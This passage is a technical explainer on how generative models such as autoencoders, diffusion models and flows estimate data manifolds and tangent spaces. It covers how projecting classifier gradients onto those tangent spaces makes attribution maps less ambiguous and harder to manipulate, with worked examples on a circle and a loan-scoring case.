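The penalty can also switch off latent dimensions that the decoder does not need. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues discuss a proof by Dai and Wipf that, under fairly strong assumptions, a VAE needs only d latent dimensions for perfect reconstruction. The other m − d dimensions then match the prior, so they add nothing to the penalty. This effect, called posterior collapse, is usually considered a defect, but it helps in estimating a manifold because the number of active dimensions is an estimate of d.

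### Tangent directions from the decoder

A small change to the code moves the decoder's output along the learned manifold, so the derivatives of the decoder are tangent directions. They form the Jacobian J, a matrix with D rows and m columns. Each column has one entry per pixel and describes how the image changes as one number in the code increases. The columns generally have different lengths and are not at right angles to each other. The singular value decomposition (SVD) replaces them with a tidier set of directions:

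$$J = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of U, called left singular vectors, are perpendicular unit vectors in the ambient space. The columns of V are also perpendicular unit vectors, but in the latent space. The diagonal matrix Σ contains the nonnegative singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …. A small step of length δ along the i-th column of V changes the image by sᵢδ along the i-th column of U.

Anders and colleagues use this to build a projector:

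1. Encode the image x to get its code z.
2. Compute J at z.
3. Calculate the SVD and keep the d left singular vectors u₁, …, u_d with the largest singular values.
4. Form the D × D matrix

$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i u_i^{\top}$$

For any vector v in the ambient space, such as an attribution, Pv is the tangent part and v − Pv is the normal part.

The decoder g(z) = (cos z, sin z) has one latent dimension and draws the unit circle. Its Jacobian is the single column (−sin z, cos z), which already has length 1. The only singular value is therefore 1, the left singular vector is the column itself, and the projector is

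$$P = \begin{pmatrix} \sin^2 z & -\sin z \cos z \\ -\sin z \cos z & \cos^2 z \end{pmatrix}$$

At the point (0.6, 0.8), the tangent direction is (−0.8, 0.6). The vector v = (1, 2) has a component of −0.8 + 1.2 = 0.4 in that direction, so its tangent part is 0.4 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−0.32, 0.24). The remainder, (1.32, 1.76), is 2.2 times (0.6, 0.8), so it points straight out from the centre.

The decoder g(z₁, z₂) = (1 + 0.01z₂)(cos z₁, sin z₁) adds a second latent dimension that barely changes the radius. At z₂ = 0, its Jacobian has singular values 1 and 0.01. Keeping only the first direction gives the same projector as before, but keeping both makes P the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Even a vector pointing straight out from the circle then counts as tangent.

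Trained networks also require the user to choose a cutoff. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) points out that an exact low-dimensional model such as PCA has singular values of zero in the normal directions, whereas those of smooth trained models are only small. The data sometimes suggest a cutoff. *Latent Geometry and Memorization in Generative Models* (2017) averaged the singular values of a generator's Jacobian over 1,000 training images and found none of significant size after the 14th. The values fell off at different rates for different classes of image, consistent with evidence that dimension varies between classes. They also fell off earlier in a network that had overfitted its training data, so the cutoff depends on the network as well as the images.

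Methods that search the latent space use a related operation without computing an SVD. They convert a gradient v in the ambient space to a latent direction, Jᵀv, and take a small step in that direction. To first order, the image then changes in proportion to JJᵀv. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) interprets this change as the projection of v onto the tangent space. But the match is exact only if all the non-zero singular values are 1, as on the circle, because

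$$JJ^{\top} = \sum_i s_i^2 \, u_i u_i^{\top}$$

The result is always tangent to the learned manifold, but it exaggerates the directions to which the decoder responds strongly. A direction with a singular value of 0.1 gets a hundredth of the weight of one with a singular value of 1.

Tangent directions can also be estimated directly from the data. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a d-dimensional plane to each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set, and projected onto that plane. This works only if the neighbours are small deformations of the image. In CIFAR-10 the neighbours were too far apart, so the researchers trained an autoencoder instead. The calculation took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

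### The diffusion route

A diffusion model is built around a denoiser, a network h that takes a noisy image and estimates the clean one. Training adds random noise of standard deviation σ to each pixel of a clean image x₀ and minimises the squared distance between x₀ and the network's output. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy image x. An ideal denoiser returns their average, weighted by how likely each one is given x, because this estimate has the smallest expected squared error.

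The average is closely related to the score, which is the gradient of the log density of noisy images. The score points in the direction in which that density rises fastest. If only one clean image x₀ existed, the noisy images would be normally distributed around it, and the score at x would be (x₀ − x)/σ². With many possible clean images, the score is the average of this expression over all of them, which means replacing x₀ with the denoiser's output:

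$$\nabla_x \log p_\sigma(x) = \frac{h(x) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

Suppose the clean data are spread evenly around the unit circle and the noisy point is (1.2, 0). With σ = 0.1, almost all the clean points that could have produced it are close to (1, 0), so the denoiser returns roughly (1, 0). The score is then about (−0.2, 0)/0.01 = (−20, 0), which points towards the circle. Martino and colleagues describe the same behaviour in denoising autoencoders, where the output minus the input points roughly towards the nearest point on the manifold.

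The denoised image is near the manifold only if the noise is small compared with the manifold's bends and gaps. If σ = 2, any point on the circle could plausibly have produced (1.2, 0), and the average of the candidates is about (0.15, 0), close to the centre. Very little noise makes the score very large. With σ = 0.01, the score at (1.2, 0) is about −2,000, and its magnitude grows without limit as σ approaches zero. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues use this growth to explain why designers often divide the network's output by σ and stop generation slightly before the noise reaches zero.

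To generate an image, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and gradually removes the noise in many small steps guided by the score. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues cite a proof by Pidstrigach that, with infinitely small steps, a learned score with a bounded error still leads to the correct manifold. The model may then produce some images too often and others too rarely, but the set of images it can produce is correct.

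A diffusion model has no decoder from a short code, so its tangent directions have to come from the denoiser. One method starts from the normal directions that Kiani and colleagues collected to estimate dimension: whatever is at right angles to all of them is tangent. The denoiser's own Jacobian offers a second method. At low noise, the denoiser moves each point to roughly the nearest point on the manifold. On the circle, this map is x/‖x‖, and its Jacobian at (0.6, 0.8) is

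$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

This equals the projector P that the circle decoder gives at that point. A trained denoiser scales the tangent directions by roughly 1 and the normal ones by roughly 0, so a user has to choose a cutoff to separate the two.

### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is an invertible network that turns D random numbers into an image with D pixel values. Because it is invertible, the density of any image has an exact formula, log p(x) = log p(z) − log |det J|, and training maximises it directly. But because the latent space has as many dimensions as the image space, the Jacobian J is square. It has no zero singular values, so a projector built from all its left singular vectors removes nothing. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues describe variants that rank the directions and treat the strongest as tangent to the manifold, and others that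 pad a short code with zeros, which makes the flow a kind of decoder. Standard flows also become numerically unstable on data near a manifold, because they have to compress a D-dimensional distribution almost onto a lower-dimensional surface while remaining invertible.

### Perfect reconstruction off the manifold

The learned manifold can be defined as the set of outputs that a trained model can produce, or as the set of images that an autoencoder reconstructs perfectly. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues show that both sets can be too large, even if the autoencoder makes no errors on real images.

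In the two-pixel example, suppose t is always between 0.2 and 0.5 in real images. The almost black image (0.01, 0.02) is then unrealistic, but the decoder still produces it from the code 0.01, and the autoencoder reconstructs it perfectly. An unrealistic image can therefore have a low reconstruction error. The tangent direction at real images is still correct in this example, so unrealistic decoder outputs matter more for methods that move a long way through the latent space than for tangent projection.

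The remedy is to decode only codes that real images produce. If reconstruction is perfect, this gives exactly the data manifold. A second generative model can learn which codes real images produce, and large image generators commonly use this two-step design.

### Holes and separate pieces

Photographs of an object on a turntable form a closed loop, because after a full turn the object looks as it did at the start. The circle decoder is a simple model of such a loop. If its codes run from 0 to 2π, two neighbouring points on either side of (1, 0) have codes at opposite ends of the range. The encoder would have to jump from one end to the other, which it can't do because neural networks are continuous.

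Every continuous encoder with one latent dimension has this problem, because it gives the same code to some pair of opposite points on the circle. As a point moves halfway round the circle, it swaps places with its opposite, so the difference between their codes changes sign. That difference varies continuously, so it must be zero somewhere along the way. The decoder then returns the same output for both points, and since they are 2 apart, the output is at least 1 away from one of them.

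Schonscheck, Chen and Lai proved a general version in *Chart Auto-Encoders for Manifold Structured Data* (2019). If the largest reconstruction error is smaller than the manifold's reach, the set of codes must have the same topology as the manifold, meaning that each can be continuously deformed into the other. The unit circle's reach is 1, which agrees with the calculation above. So a d-dimensional latent space without holes cannot accurately represent a d-dimensional loop, sphere or torus everywhere.

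A trained network usually confines the failure to a small region. On the circle, the code changes smoothly from one end of its range to the other over most of the loop, then returns within a short arc. The network reconstructs points in that arc elsewhere on the circle, so it gives them the tangent directions of the wrong points.

Extra latent dimensions solve the problem for reconstruction. A circle fits in two dimensions, and 2d + 1 dimensions are enough for any d-dimensional manifold. But the decoder then has more latent directions than the manifold has dimensions, and the user has to decide which of them are tangent to the manifold.

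Schonscheck and colleagues instead cover the manifold with several overlapping pieces, or charts, each with its own small latent space. Two charts are enough for the circle, each covering slightly more than half. Another network estimates which chart an image belongs to. On a double torus, a surface with two holes, an autoencoder with a single two-dimensional latent space destroyed the shape, and one with three dimensions left some points separated from the rest. Four charts preserved both holes, and new samples stayed on the surface.

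However, charts make it harder to move between images, because a path may have to switch from one latent space to another. The proof that a chart autoencoder can reach a worst-case error of ε also requires a number of training points that grows roughly as ε to the power −d. For d = 10, halving the error multiplies that number by about a thousand.

A manifold in separate pieces causes a similar mismatch, because some codes in a connected latent space must decode to images in the gaps. The decoder's output changes very quickly around these codes, because it crosses from one piece to another within a short distance in the latent space. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues describe a method that detects such codes by the size of the decoder's Jacobian and rejects them. They also describe splitting the images by class, or into clusters found automatically, and training a separate model on each part.

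### The right manifold with the wrong distribution

Flows and VAEs are likelihood-based models, so training raises their probability density at the training images, directly in a flow and through a lower bound in a VAE. Both spread their density over the whole ambient space, which causes a problem if the data lie on a thin set.

Suppose the data are evenly distributed around the unit circle. Model A spreads its probability evenly over a ring of width 0.02 around the circle. Model B uses a ring of width 0.01 but puts 90 per cent of its probability on the left half. The density of A is 1/(2π × 0.02), or about 8, everywhere on its ring. The density of B is about 28.6 on the left and 3.2 on the right. B has the higher average log density at the data points, 2.26 against 2.07 for A, even though it generates nine points on the left for every one on the right.

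Making the ring thinner raises the likelihood without limit, so the gain can outweigh the penalty for any error in how the model distributes probability along the manifold. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues call this manifold overfitting. They proved in earlier work that for any distribution on the manifold, right or wrong, there is a sequence of models that approaches it while the likelihood goes to infinity. Dai and Wipf proved a similar result for VAEs. Measuring the likelihood of test images does not detect the error, because they lie on the same manifold and their likelihood also goes to infinity.

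Manifold overfitting need not harm a tangent projector, which depends on the manifold's shape and not on how common each image is. It does affect methods that sample from the model, for example to fill in a missing part of an image. The two-step design avoids the problem if m = d and reconstruction is perfect, because the codes then fill their latent space and likelihood training works normally. Diffusion models avoid it by learning from noisy images, whose distribution extends beyond the manifold at every noise level.

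### The number of latent dimensions

If m is smaller than d, different images have to share a code. Under a squared loss, the best reconstruction is the average of the images that share that code. For example, if a code records how far a digit leans but not how thick its strokes are, the decoder averages thick and thin strokes, which makes the edges grey. The tangent space also lacks the directions that the code doesn't record, so the projection discards them even if a classifier relies on them.

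If m is too large, the tangent space can include nearly every direction. Projecting a random vector onto an m-dimensional subspace keeps, on average, m/D of its squared length, or about √(m/D) of its length. Bordt and colleagues use √(m/D) as a baseline for judging whether an attribution is related to the manifold. For their digits, with 10 latent dimensions and 1,024 pixels, the baseline is about 0.1. If m = D, it is 1, and a random vector counts as fully tangent.

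This limited which models Bordt and colleagues could use. Hierarchical VAEs, which have several layers of codes, produced much better images but needed nearly as many latent dimensions as there were pixel values. For CIFAR-10, they therefore used an ordinary autoencoder with 144 latent dimensions, passed all the photographs through it, and trained their classifier on the reconstructions. Every image was then an output of the decoder, but the classifier had learned from simplified photographs, so results about it may not carry over to a classifier trained on the originals.

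### Image generators in 2025 and 2026

Most of the leading image generators in 2025 and 2026 are diffusion models or closely related models trained by flow matching, in which a network learns the direction of travel along straight lines between noise and images. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues cite a proof that, with suitable settings, the flow-matching objective is equivalent to that of a diffusion model, so the network also provides a score. Some other systems, including the image generator that OpenAI added to GPT-4o in 2025, are autoregressive and build an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a text.

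Many diffusion models work in a latent space. An autoencoder first compresses the images, and the diffusion model then learns the distribution of the codes. On CIFAR-10, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues found that the score grew much less towards the end of generation with codes of 256 numbers than with all 3,072 pixel values. But large systems use much longer codes. The original Stable Diffusion encodes a 512 by 512 pixel image as 16,384 numbers, and Stable Diffusion 3 encodes a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image as 262,144.

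| Model | Pixel values D | Latent dimension m | √(m/D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordt and colleagues, digits | 1,024 | 10 | 0.10 |
| The same digits, enlarged | 65,536 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Bordt and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 144 | 0.22 |
| Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 256 | 0.29 |
| Stable Diffusion (original) | 786,432 | 16,384 | 0.14 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 3,145,728 | 262,144 | 0.29 |
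| Any standard normalizing flow | D | D | 1 |

By this measure, the tangent space of Stable Diffusion's decoder still excludes most of a random vector. But its 16,384 tangent directions are hundreds of times more than the 26 to 43 dimensions that Pope and colleagues estimated for ImageNet. Even if that estimate is too low, most codes of this length do not decode to a realistic picture, because the autoencoder only compresses images. The diffusion model separates realistic codes from the rest. Finding a low-dimensional tangent space would therefore require using the denoiser to find the tangent directions among the codes and the decoder's Jacobian to convert them to pixels.

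This is possible in principle but takes a lot of memory or computation. The Jacobian of the original Stable Diffusion decoder has about 13 billion entries for a single image, or 52 gigabytes at four bytes each. Software can multiply a vector by this matrix without storing it, but finding the leading directions takes many of these products, and how many directions to keep is still a matter of judgement.

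Other generators present different obstacles. The pixel mean flow models of 2026 generate images directly from noise with as many dimensions as the image, so they have no short code. An autoregressive model makes a new random choice for each piece of the image, so no single short code describes the whole picture. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train a generator to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. GANs have short codes, such as the 128 numbers BigGAN uses. But a standard GAN has no encoder, so a user has to search for the code of a given photograph, and the generator may not be able to reproduce the photograph closely.

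Newer methods can also separate tangent from normal directions without a decoder. *MaDeL* (2026) splits a generative model's training loss into two parts, using one encoder for tangent directions and another for normal ones. It proves that gradients through the two encoders lie in the tangent and normal spaces respectively if both encoders are locally optimal, a condition that real training only approximates. For explaining classifiers, the most practical source of a low-dimensional tangent space is still a small autoencoder trained for the purpose, which works well for digits but blurs detailed photographs.

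## Why training data leave part of the gradient undetermined, and how projection removes it

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on two features, income and tax, and every applicant's tax is exactly 0.4 times their income. The data then lie on a line in a two-dimensional ambient space. A linear classifier with the weights (1, 0) gives each applicant a score equal to their income. A classifier with the weights (3, −5) gives the same scores, because 3 × income − 5 × 0.4 × income = income, so we can't tell the two classifiers apart by how they score applicants.

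Their gradients are very different. The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, so the first gradient shows that tax plays no part, while the second shows that tax has the larger weight and counts against the applicant. Each gradient correctly describes its own classifier. The weights differ by (2, −5), which is 5 times the line's normal vector (0.4, −1). Adding any multiple of this normal vector to the weights leaves the score of any point on the line unchanged.

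Tangent projection removes the difference. The line runs in the direction (1, 0.4), whose squared length is 1.16, and both weight vectors have a dot product of 1 with it. Each therefore projects to (1, 0.4)/1.16, or about (0.86, 0.34). The projection gives tax a weight of 0.34, although the first classifier never uses tax. A third classifier with these projected weights would give each applicant the same score as the first two, and its weight vector is the shortest of any classifier that gives those scores. In effect, projection explains this third classifier instead of the one the bank uses.

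This matters if the tax rate changes. At a rate of 30 per cent, the first classifier's score still equals income, the second's rises to 1.5 times income, and the third's falls to about 0.97 times income. We can calculate these changes from the original weights but not from the projected ones.

The projection also depends on the units. If tax is measured in units a tenth as large, so that tax = 4 × income, the weights (1, 0) project to about (0.06, 0.24). Tax then gets four times the weight of income. Pixels share a unit, so this is less of a problem for images.

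### The extension theorem

Anders and colleagues proved that the same freedom exists on curved manifolds. Let M be a smooth d-dimensional manifold in $\mathbb{R}^D$ that includes all its limit points, and let f be any smooth function on M. At each point x of M, choose any normal vector v(x), as long as the choice varies smoothly. Then there is a smooth function F on the whole ambient space that equals f on M and has the gradient

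$$\nabla F(x) = \nabla_M f(x) + v(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } M$$

Here $\nabla_M f$ is the tangent part, which the values of f on M determine completely. The proof constructs F in three steps:

1. Near any point of M, use coordinates $y_1, \ldots, y_D$ that flatten the manifold. The first d run along M, and the others are zero on M.
2. In these coordinates, define $F(y) = f(y_1, \ldots, y_d) + \sum_{i>d} v_i\, y_i$. On M the sum is zero, so F equals f, but the derivative of F in the i-th normal direction is $v_i$.
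3. Cover M with such patches and blend the local functions, using smooth weights that add up to 1 everywhere. All the local functions equal f on M, so the blending does not affect the gradient there.

The unit circle gives a simple example. Let the score of a point on the circle be its height y. Two functions that fit are

$$F_1 = y \qquad \text{and} \qquad F_2 = y - 2.5\,(x^2 + y^2 - 1)$$

F₁ and F₂ agree everywhere on the circle because the bracket is zero there. At the point (0.6, 0.8), the gradient of F₁ is (0, 1) and that of F₂ is (−3, −3). According to the first gradient, only height matters, and increasing it raises the score. According to the second, both coordinates matter equally, and increasing either one lowers the score.

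### How much of the map is free

A classifier's scores on the manifold determine the d tangent components of its gradient but not the D − d normal components. Anders and colleagues showed that, for any classifier and any target map, such as a drawing of an unrelated object, there is another classifier with the same scores on all the data whose gradient is close to the target. If the gradient and the target are both scaled so that their entries lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared error is at most d/D, because the D − d normal entries match exactly and the d tangent entries are each wrong by at most 1.

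For the digits with d = 10 and D = 1,024, the bound is about 0.0098. Its square root is 0.099, so the typical error is at most about a tenth of the range of the map. Enlarging the same digits to 256 by 256 pixels lowers the bound to 0.00015, although it adds no information to the images.

The bound holds in coordinates that follow the manifold, but a heat map uses pixels, and the ten tangent directions do not correspond to any ten pixels. Classifiers that agree on the data must share the tangent part of the map, whichever pixels it falls on, so their maps can differ only in the normal part. If a target map is unrelated to the manifold, its tangent part contains on average only d/D of its squared length, and the bound is a fair guide. But freedom in the normal directions does not help reproduce a target that lies in the tangent space, such as the pattern of a stroke getting thicker.

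The proof also covers Input × Gradient and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of the score backwards through the network's layers. The researchers confirmed on trained image classifiers that explanation maps can change almost completely while the predictions stay nearly the same.

### Why projected gradients agree

Anders and colleagues propose replacing the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ with its tangent part, $P\,\nabla f(x)$, where $P$ projects onto the tangent space of the data manifold at $x$. This projected gradient is the same for all classifiers that give the same scores on the manifold.

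To see why, suppose f and $\tilde f$ agree on M, and let γ(t) be any curve in M that passes through x at t = 0. The two functions have the same values all along the curve, so they also change at the same rate:

$$\nabla f(x) \cdot \gamma'(0) = \nabla \tilde f(x) \cdot \gamma'(0)$$

The difference between the gradients is therefore at right angles to γ′(0). Every tangent vector is the velocity of some such curve, so the difference is normal to M, and P removes it. On the circle, the gradients (0, 1) and (−3, −3) both project to (−0.48, 0.36).

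A projected gradient therefore depends only on the shape of the manifold and the scores on it, and omits any property of the network that does not affect those scores. In some applications, this loses nothing of interest. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) applies tangent projection to the outputs of networks that represent an angle as a point on a circle. Moving the output directly away from the centre does not change the angle, so the normal part has no effect on the prediction. The input of an image classifier is different, because moving an image off the manifold can change its score.

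A map can also be tangent to the manifold without explaining the classifier. Bordt and colleagues point out that a method could return a random tangent vector for each image. Its maps would look structured but have nothing to do with the classifier. A projected gradient avoids this problem because it still measures how the classifier's score changes along the manifold.

For Input × Gradient, the order of projection and multiplication matters. For an applicant with an income of 1 and a tax of 0.4, the attributions of the two classifiers are (1, 0) and (3, −2). Projecting these attributions gives different results, (0.86, 0.34) and (1.90, 0.76). Projecting the weights first and then multiplying by the input gives (0.86, 0.14) for both classifiers, and these values add up to the score of 1. Anders and colleagues project the weights first.

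Integrated Gradients is harder to project because it takes gradients along a path that usually leaves the manifold, and points off the manifold have no tangent space. The researchers therefore used the tangent space of the original image for the whole path. The proof does not cover this shortcut, but they found that it made the maps more robust in practice.

### Projection with an estimated tangent space

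The tangent space of real images has to be estimated, either from a plane through an image's nearest neighbours or from an autoencoder. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Anders and colleagues used a plane with 30 dimensions, enough to reconstruct the images well. For MNIST, 30 falls between the dimensions estimated from neighbour distances and those estimated from diffusion models.

The 48-hour calculation for CIFAR-10 used a separate autoencoder for each class. Backpropagation computes the decoder's Jacobian one row at a time, and the Jacobian has 3,072 rows for a CIFAR-10 image. The paper notes that differentiating forwards from the code would be faster, but still describes the task as computationally demanding and challenging for ImageNet.

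Without projection, the maps of the altered classifiers matched an arbitrary target with a structural similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The maps of the original and altered classifiers looked much alike after projection. Projected maps were also considerably harder to manipulate when the researchers altered classifiers for that purpose. They were less noisy and did well in a test on Fashion-MNIST that removes the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how fast the network's confidence falls.

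These results show that an estimated tangent space can be good enough, but the method is sensitive to errors when the normal part of the gradient is large. Anders and colleagues give an example with three features: gender (coded as 1 or −1), income and tax. A classifier with the weights (0.9, 0.1, 0) relies mostly on gender, which has 90 per cent of the total weight. The weights (0.9, 400.1, −1000) produce the same scores, but gender's share falls below 0.1 per cent. Projecting either set of weights using the correct tax rate of 0.4 gives about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03), in which gender's share is 88 per cent.

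If the tax rate is estimated as 0.41, the second set of weights projects to about (0.9, −8.5, −3.5), and gender's share is only 7 per cent. An error of 0.01 in the slope of the tangent space is enough to hide the discrimination again.

### Noise constrains the normal directions

The argument so far assumes that the data lie exactly on the manifold. Real data deviate from it somewhat, and these deviations give the classifier information about the normal directions.

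Suppose deductions and surcharges change each applicant's tax by a random amount of typical size σ, and the bank wants a score equal to income. The weights (1, 0) still fit perfectly, but the weights (3, −5) now make errors five times the size of the random amount, for a mean squared error of 25σ². With enough data, training can therefore identify (1, 0) as the best weights. The projected weights, (0.86, 0.34), fit slightly worse. Here the normal part of the gradient contains evidence that the score depends on income and not on tax, and projection discards that evidence.

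If the random changes instead move applicants at right angles to the line, and the desired score depends only on position along the line, projection gives exactly the best weights, (0.86, 0.34). So whether the normal part is informative depends on where the noise comes from.

He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, studied how fast this second kind of noise determines the weights. For linear networks with N training examples, they proved that the best-fitting normal weights satisfy, with high probability when N is large,

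$$\lVert w_{\text{normal}} \rVert \le \frac{C}{\sigma \sqrt{N}}$$

where C does not depend on σ or N. With 50,000 examples, the limit is about 0.045C for σ = 0.1 and 4.5C for σ = 0.001. Thin data can therefore lead to large normal weights, because the fit exploits tiny accidental differences between examples.

However, training may never reach this fit. Gradient descent needs time proportional to 1/σ² to settle the normal weights, so it takes 10,000 times as long for σ = 0.001 as for σ = 0.1. Small random batches can reduce this to roughly 1/σ. In experiments with non-linear networks, He and colleagues needed far more data to control the normal derivatives than the linear formula suggests. Noise weakens the claim that training data leave the normal directions undetermined, but noise with a very small σ may have almost no effect in a training run of ordinary length.

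Deliberately adding noise to the training images has a stronger effect. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) cites a result that, under certain conditions, this noise acts like a penalty on large input gradients. The noise also reduces accuracy. He et al. warn that on a curved manifold, uniform noise can make the labels inconsistent, because it can move examples from different parts of the manifold to the same place.

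### What ordinary training leaves behind

The extension theorem proves that classifiers with misleading gradients exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. For linear classifiers, the outcome of training is known exactly. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) explains that each step of gradient descent adds a combination of training examples to the weights. If all the examples lie on a line through the origin, the weights can only move parallel to that line, so their component perpendicular to it keeps its initial value. *Direction Matters* (2020) describes the result as the perfect fit closest to the initial weights.

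In the two-feature example, training from (0, 0) ends at (0.86, 0.34), so the gradient is already tangent and projection changes nothing. Training from (0, 1) ends at about (0.52, 1.21), and training from (0, −1) ends at about (1.21, −0.52). These last two runs use the same data and produce the same scores, but their gradients have opposite signs for tax, even though neither classifier was tampered with.

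Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a similar result for a simple neural network. Its neurons output zero for negative inputs, and training changes only the first layer. If the data lie in a d-dimensional linear subspace, the normal part of the first-layer weights never changes. With standard random starting weights, the normal part of the gradient at any data point is then almost certain to satisfy

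$$\lVert (I - P)\,\nabla f(x) \rVert \ge \sqrt{\frac{k}{m} \cdot \frac{D-d}{2D}}$$

where k of the m neurons are active. With half the neurons active, d = 10 and D = 1,024, the lower limit is about 0.5, and a matching upper limit is about 1.

This leftover gradient affects how the network behaves. Under further assumptions, including that the network has few neurons compared with the number of normal dimensions, Melamed and colleagues proved that moving any data point along one fixed normal direction can change its predicted class. For points near the decision boundary, the required step is much smaller than the norm of the data point. The normal gradient is random, but it correctly describes how the network responds to such changes, so an explanation that leaves it out would hide this weakness.

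Common training settings, such as smaller initial weights and weight decay, can shrink the leftover part of the gradient. Weight decay is a penalty that shrinks all weights a little at every step. After T steps with step size η and penalty λ, it multiplies the normal weights by $(1 - \eta\lambda)^T$, which is about 0.08 for η = 0.05, λ = 0.0005 and T = 100,000. In tests on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller initial weights made a three-layer network much harder to fool with normal changes but had almost no effect on how easily tangent changes fooled it.

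These proofs require a flat manifold, and Melamed and colleagues leave the curved case as an open problem. On a curved manifold, a direction that is normal at one image can be tangent at another, so training changes the weights in that direction. To capture 95 per cent of the variance, a flat subspace needs 153 dimensions for MNIST and 216 for CIFAR-10, far more than the intrinsic dimensions estimated from neighbour distances. The theory applies most directly to directions in which the training images do not vary at all.

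MNIST has some such directions. He and colleagues took a network with 98 per cent accuracy and changed its first-layer weights along the direction in which the images vary least. The output for a test image stayed the same until they also moved the image in that direction. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) argues that a similar split exists inside networks, where the response to changes outside a layer's usual range of activity comes mainly from the random starting weights.

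Normal and tangent directions are hard to separate in practice. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) notes that a linear method such as PCA can find some normal directions, but may misclassify others as tangent if the manifold is curved.

Bordt and colleagues proved that ordinary training does not guarantee tangent gradients on a curved manifold either, even when the network is highly accurate. They constructed a classification problem for which the maximum-margin network, the kind of solution that training tends towards, makes no test errors, yet its gradient is tangent to the manifold for about half of the data and normal to it for the other half. But they designed this problem to produce the failure, and the gradients of ordinary image classifiers are more tangent than random vectors, as the next section describes.

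### Adding the same function to every score

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, identified a separate ambiguity that has nothing to do with manifolds. Adding the same function s(x) to all K scores leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{f_c(x) + s(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j(x) + s(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

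No prediction changes for any input, on or off the manifold. But the gradient of every score changes by ∇s(x), which can be anything.

Tangent projection does not solve this problem. Suppose the bank's classifier has two classes, "approve" and "refuse", whose scores are income and 0. Subtracting twice the income from both gives −income and −2 × income. The difference between the scores stays the same for every applicant, but the gradient of the "approve" score changes from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), and its projected gradient from (0.86, 0.34) to (−0.86, −0.34). The proof that projected gradients agree still holds, because it requires the scores themselves to be equal on the manifold, and here they are not.

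Explaining the difference between two scores removes the ambiguity, because s(x) cancels. In the example, the gradient of "approve" minus "refuse" is (1, 0) both before and after the change. The gradient of the training loss is also unaffected, since the loss depends only on the probabilities. Gradients of probabilities can still differ greatly from gradients of scores. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) describes cases in which a feature's gradient is zero after softmax but can be any size before it. A follow-up, *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), shows that the attributions of VGG19, a standard image classifier, can be changed without changing its final outputs.

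Srinivas and Fleuret also show that nearly equal functions can have very different gradients. Adding a ripple of height 0.001 with a frequency of 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 10. Likewise, two classifiers whose scores agree only approximately along the manifold can have different projected gradients. In practice, the stability of tangent projection also depends on the networks being reasonably smooth.

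Although score gradients can be arbitrary, those of ordinary networks often show recognisable shapes. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the scores also roughly model how likely an image is within each class, so their gradients reflect what the data look like. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100 with an extra objective that made this implicit model either better or worse. Improving the model gave clearer gradient maps that better identified unimportant pixels, but accuracy fell from 78 to 72 per cent.

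The improved network's maps even identified the original network's unimportant pixels better than the original's own gradients did. Much of the quality of a useful-looking map can therefore come from knowledge of the data. The researchers advise against using score gradients to explain classifiers. If there is no alternative, they recommend using only networks trained with this extra objective or with a penalty on large gradients.

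## How closely gradients follow the manifold, and why robust training helps

Training data leave the part of a classifier's gradient normal to the manifold largely undetermined, so its size in a trained network has to be measured. This requires the tangent space at each image, which nobody knows exactly for photographs. Bordt and colleagues avoided the problem by generating their own images.

### Image sets with a known manifold

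They built their main dataset, MNIST32, in five steps:

1. Train a variational autoencoder with ten latent dimensions on the handwritten digits of MNIST.
2. Train a labelling network on the autoencoder's reconstructions. It matched the original labels for 96 per cent of test images.
3. Draw ten random numbers from the prior, decode them into a 32 by 32 image, and let the labelling network assign a digit. Keep the image with a probability equal to the square of that network's confidence. An image with a confidence of 0.9 survives 81 per cent of the time, and one with a confidence of 0.5 only 25 per cent.
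4. Compute the tangent space at the image from the decoder's Jacobian.
5. Train the classifier under study on the new images and labels.

Every image in MNIST32 is an output of the decoder, so the tangent space at each image is exact. The researchers used an ordinary autoencoder's reconstructions for CIFAR-10, handwritten characters, chest X-rays labelled for pneumonia, and photographs of the retina labelled for diabetic eye disease. The autoencoder for the retina photographs needed 6,272 latent dimensions for 150,528 pixel values.

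### The tangent fraction

For an attribution v and the projector P onto the tangent space at the image, the measure is

$$T(v) = \frac{\lVert Pv \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The tangent fraction T is 1 for an attribution tangent to the manifold and 0 for one normal to it. A random vector has a T of about √(d/D), which is 0.1 for MNIST32, so only higher values indicate a relation to the manifold. In the example of the bank that scores applicants on income and tax, each applicant gets the same score from the weights (1, 0) as from (3, −5), but T is 0.93 for the first and 0.16 for the second.

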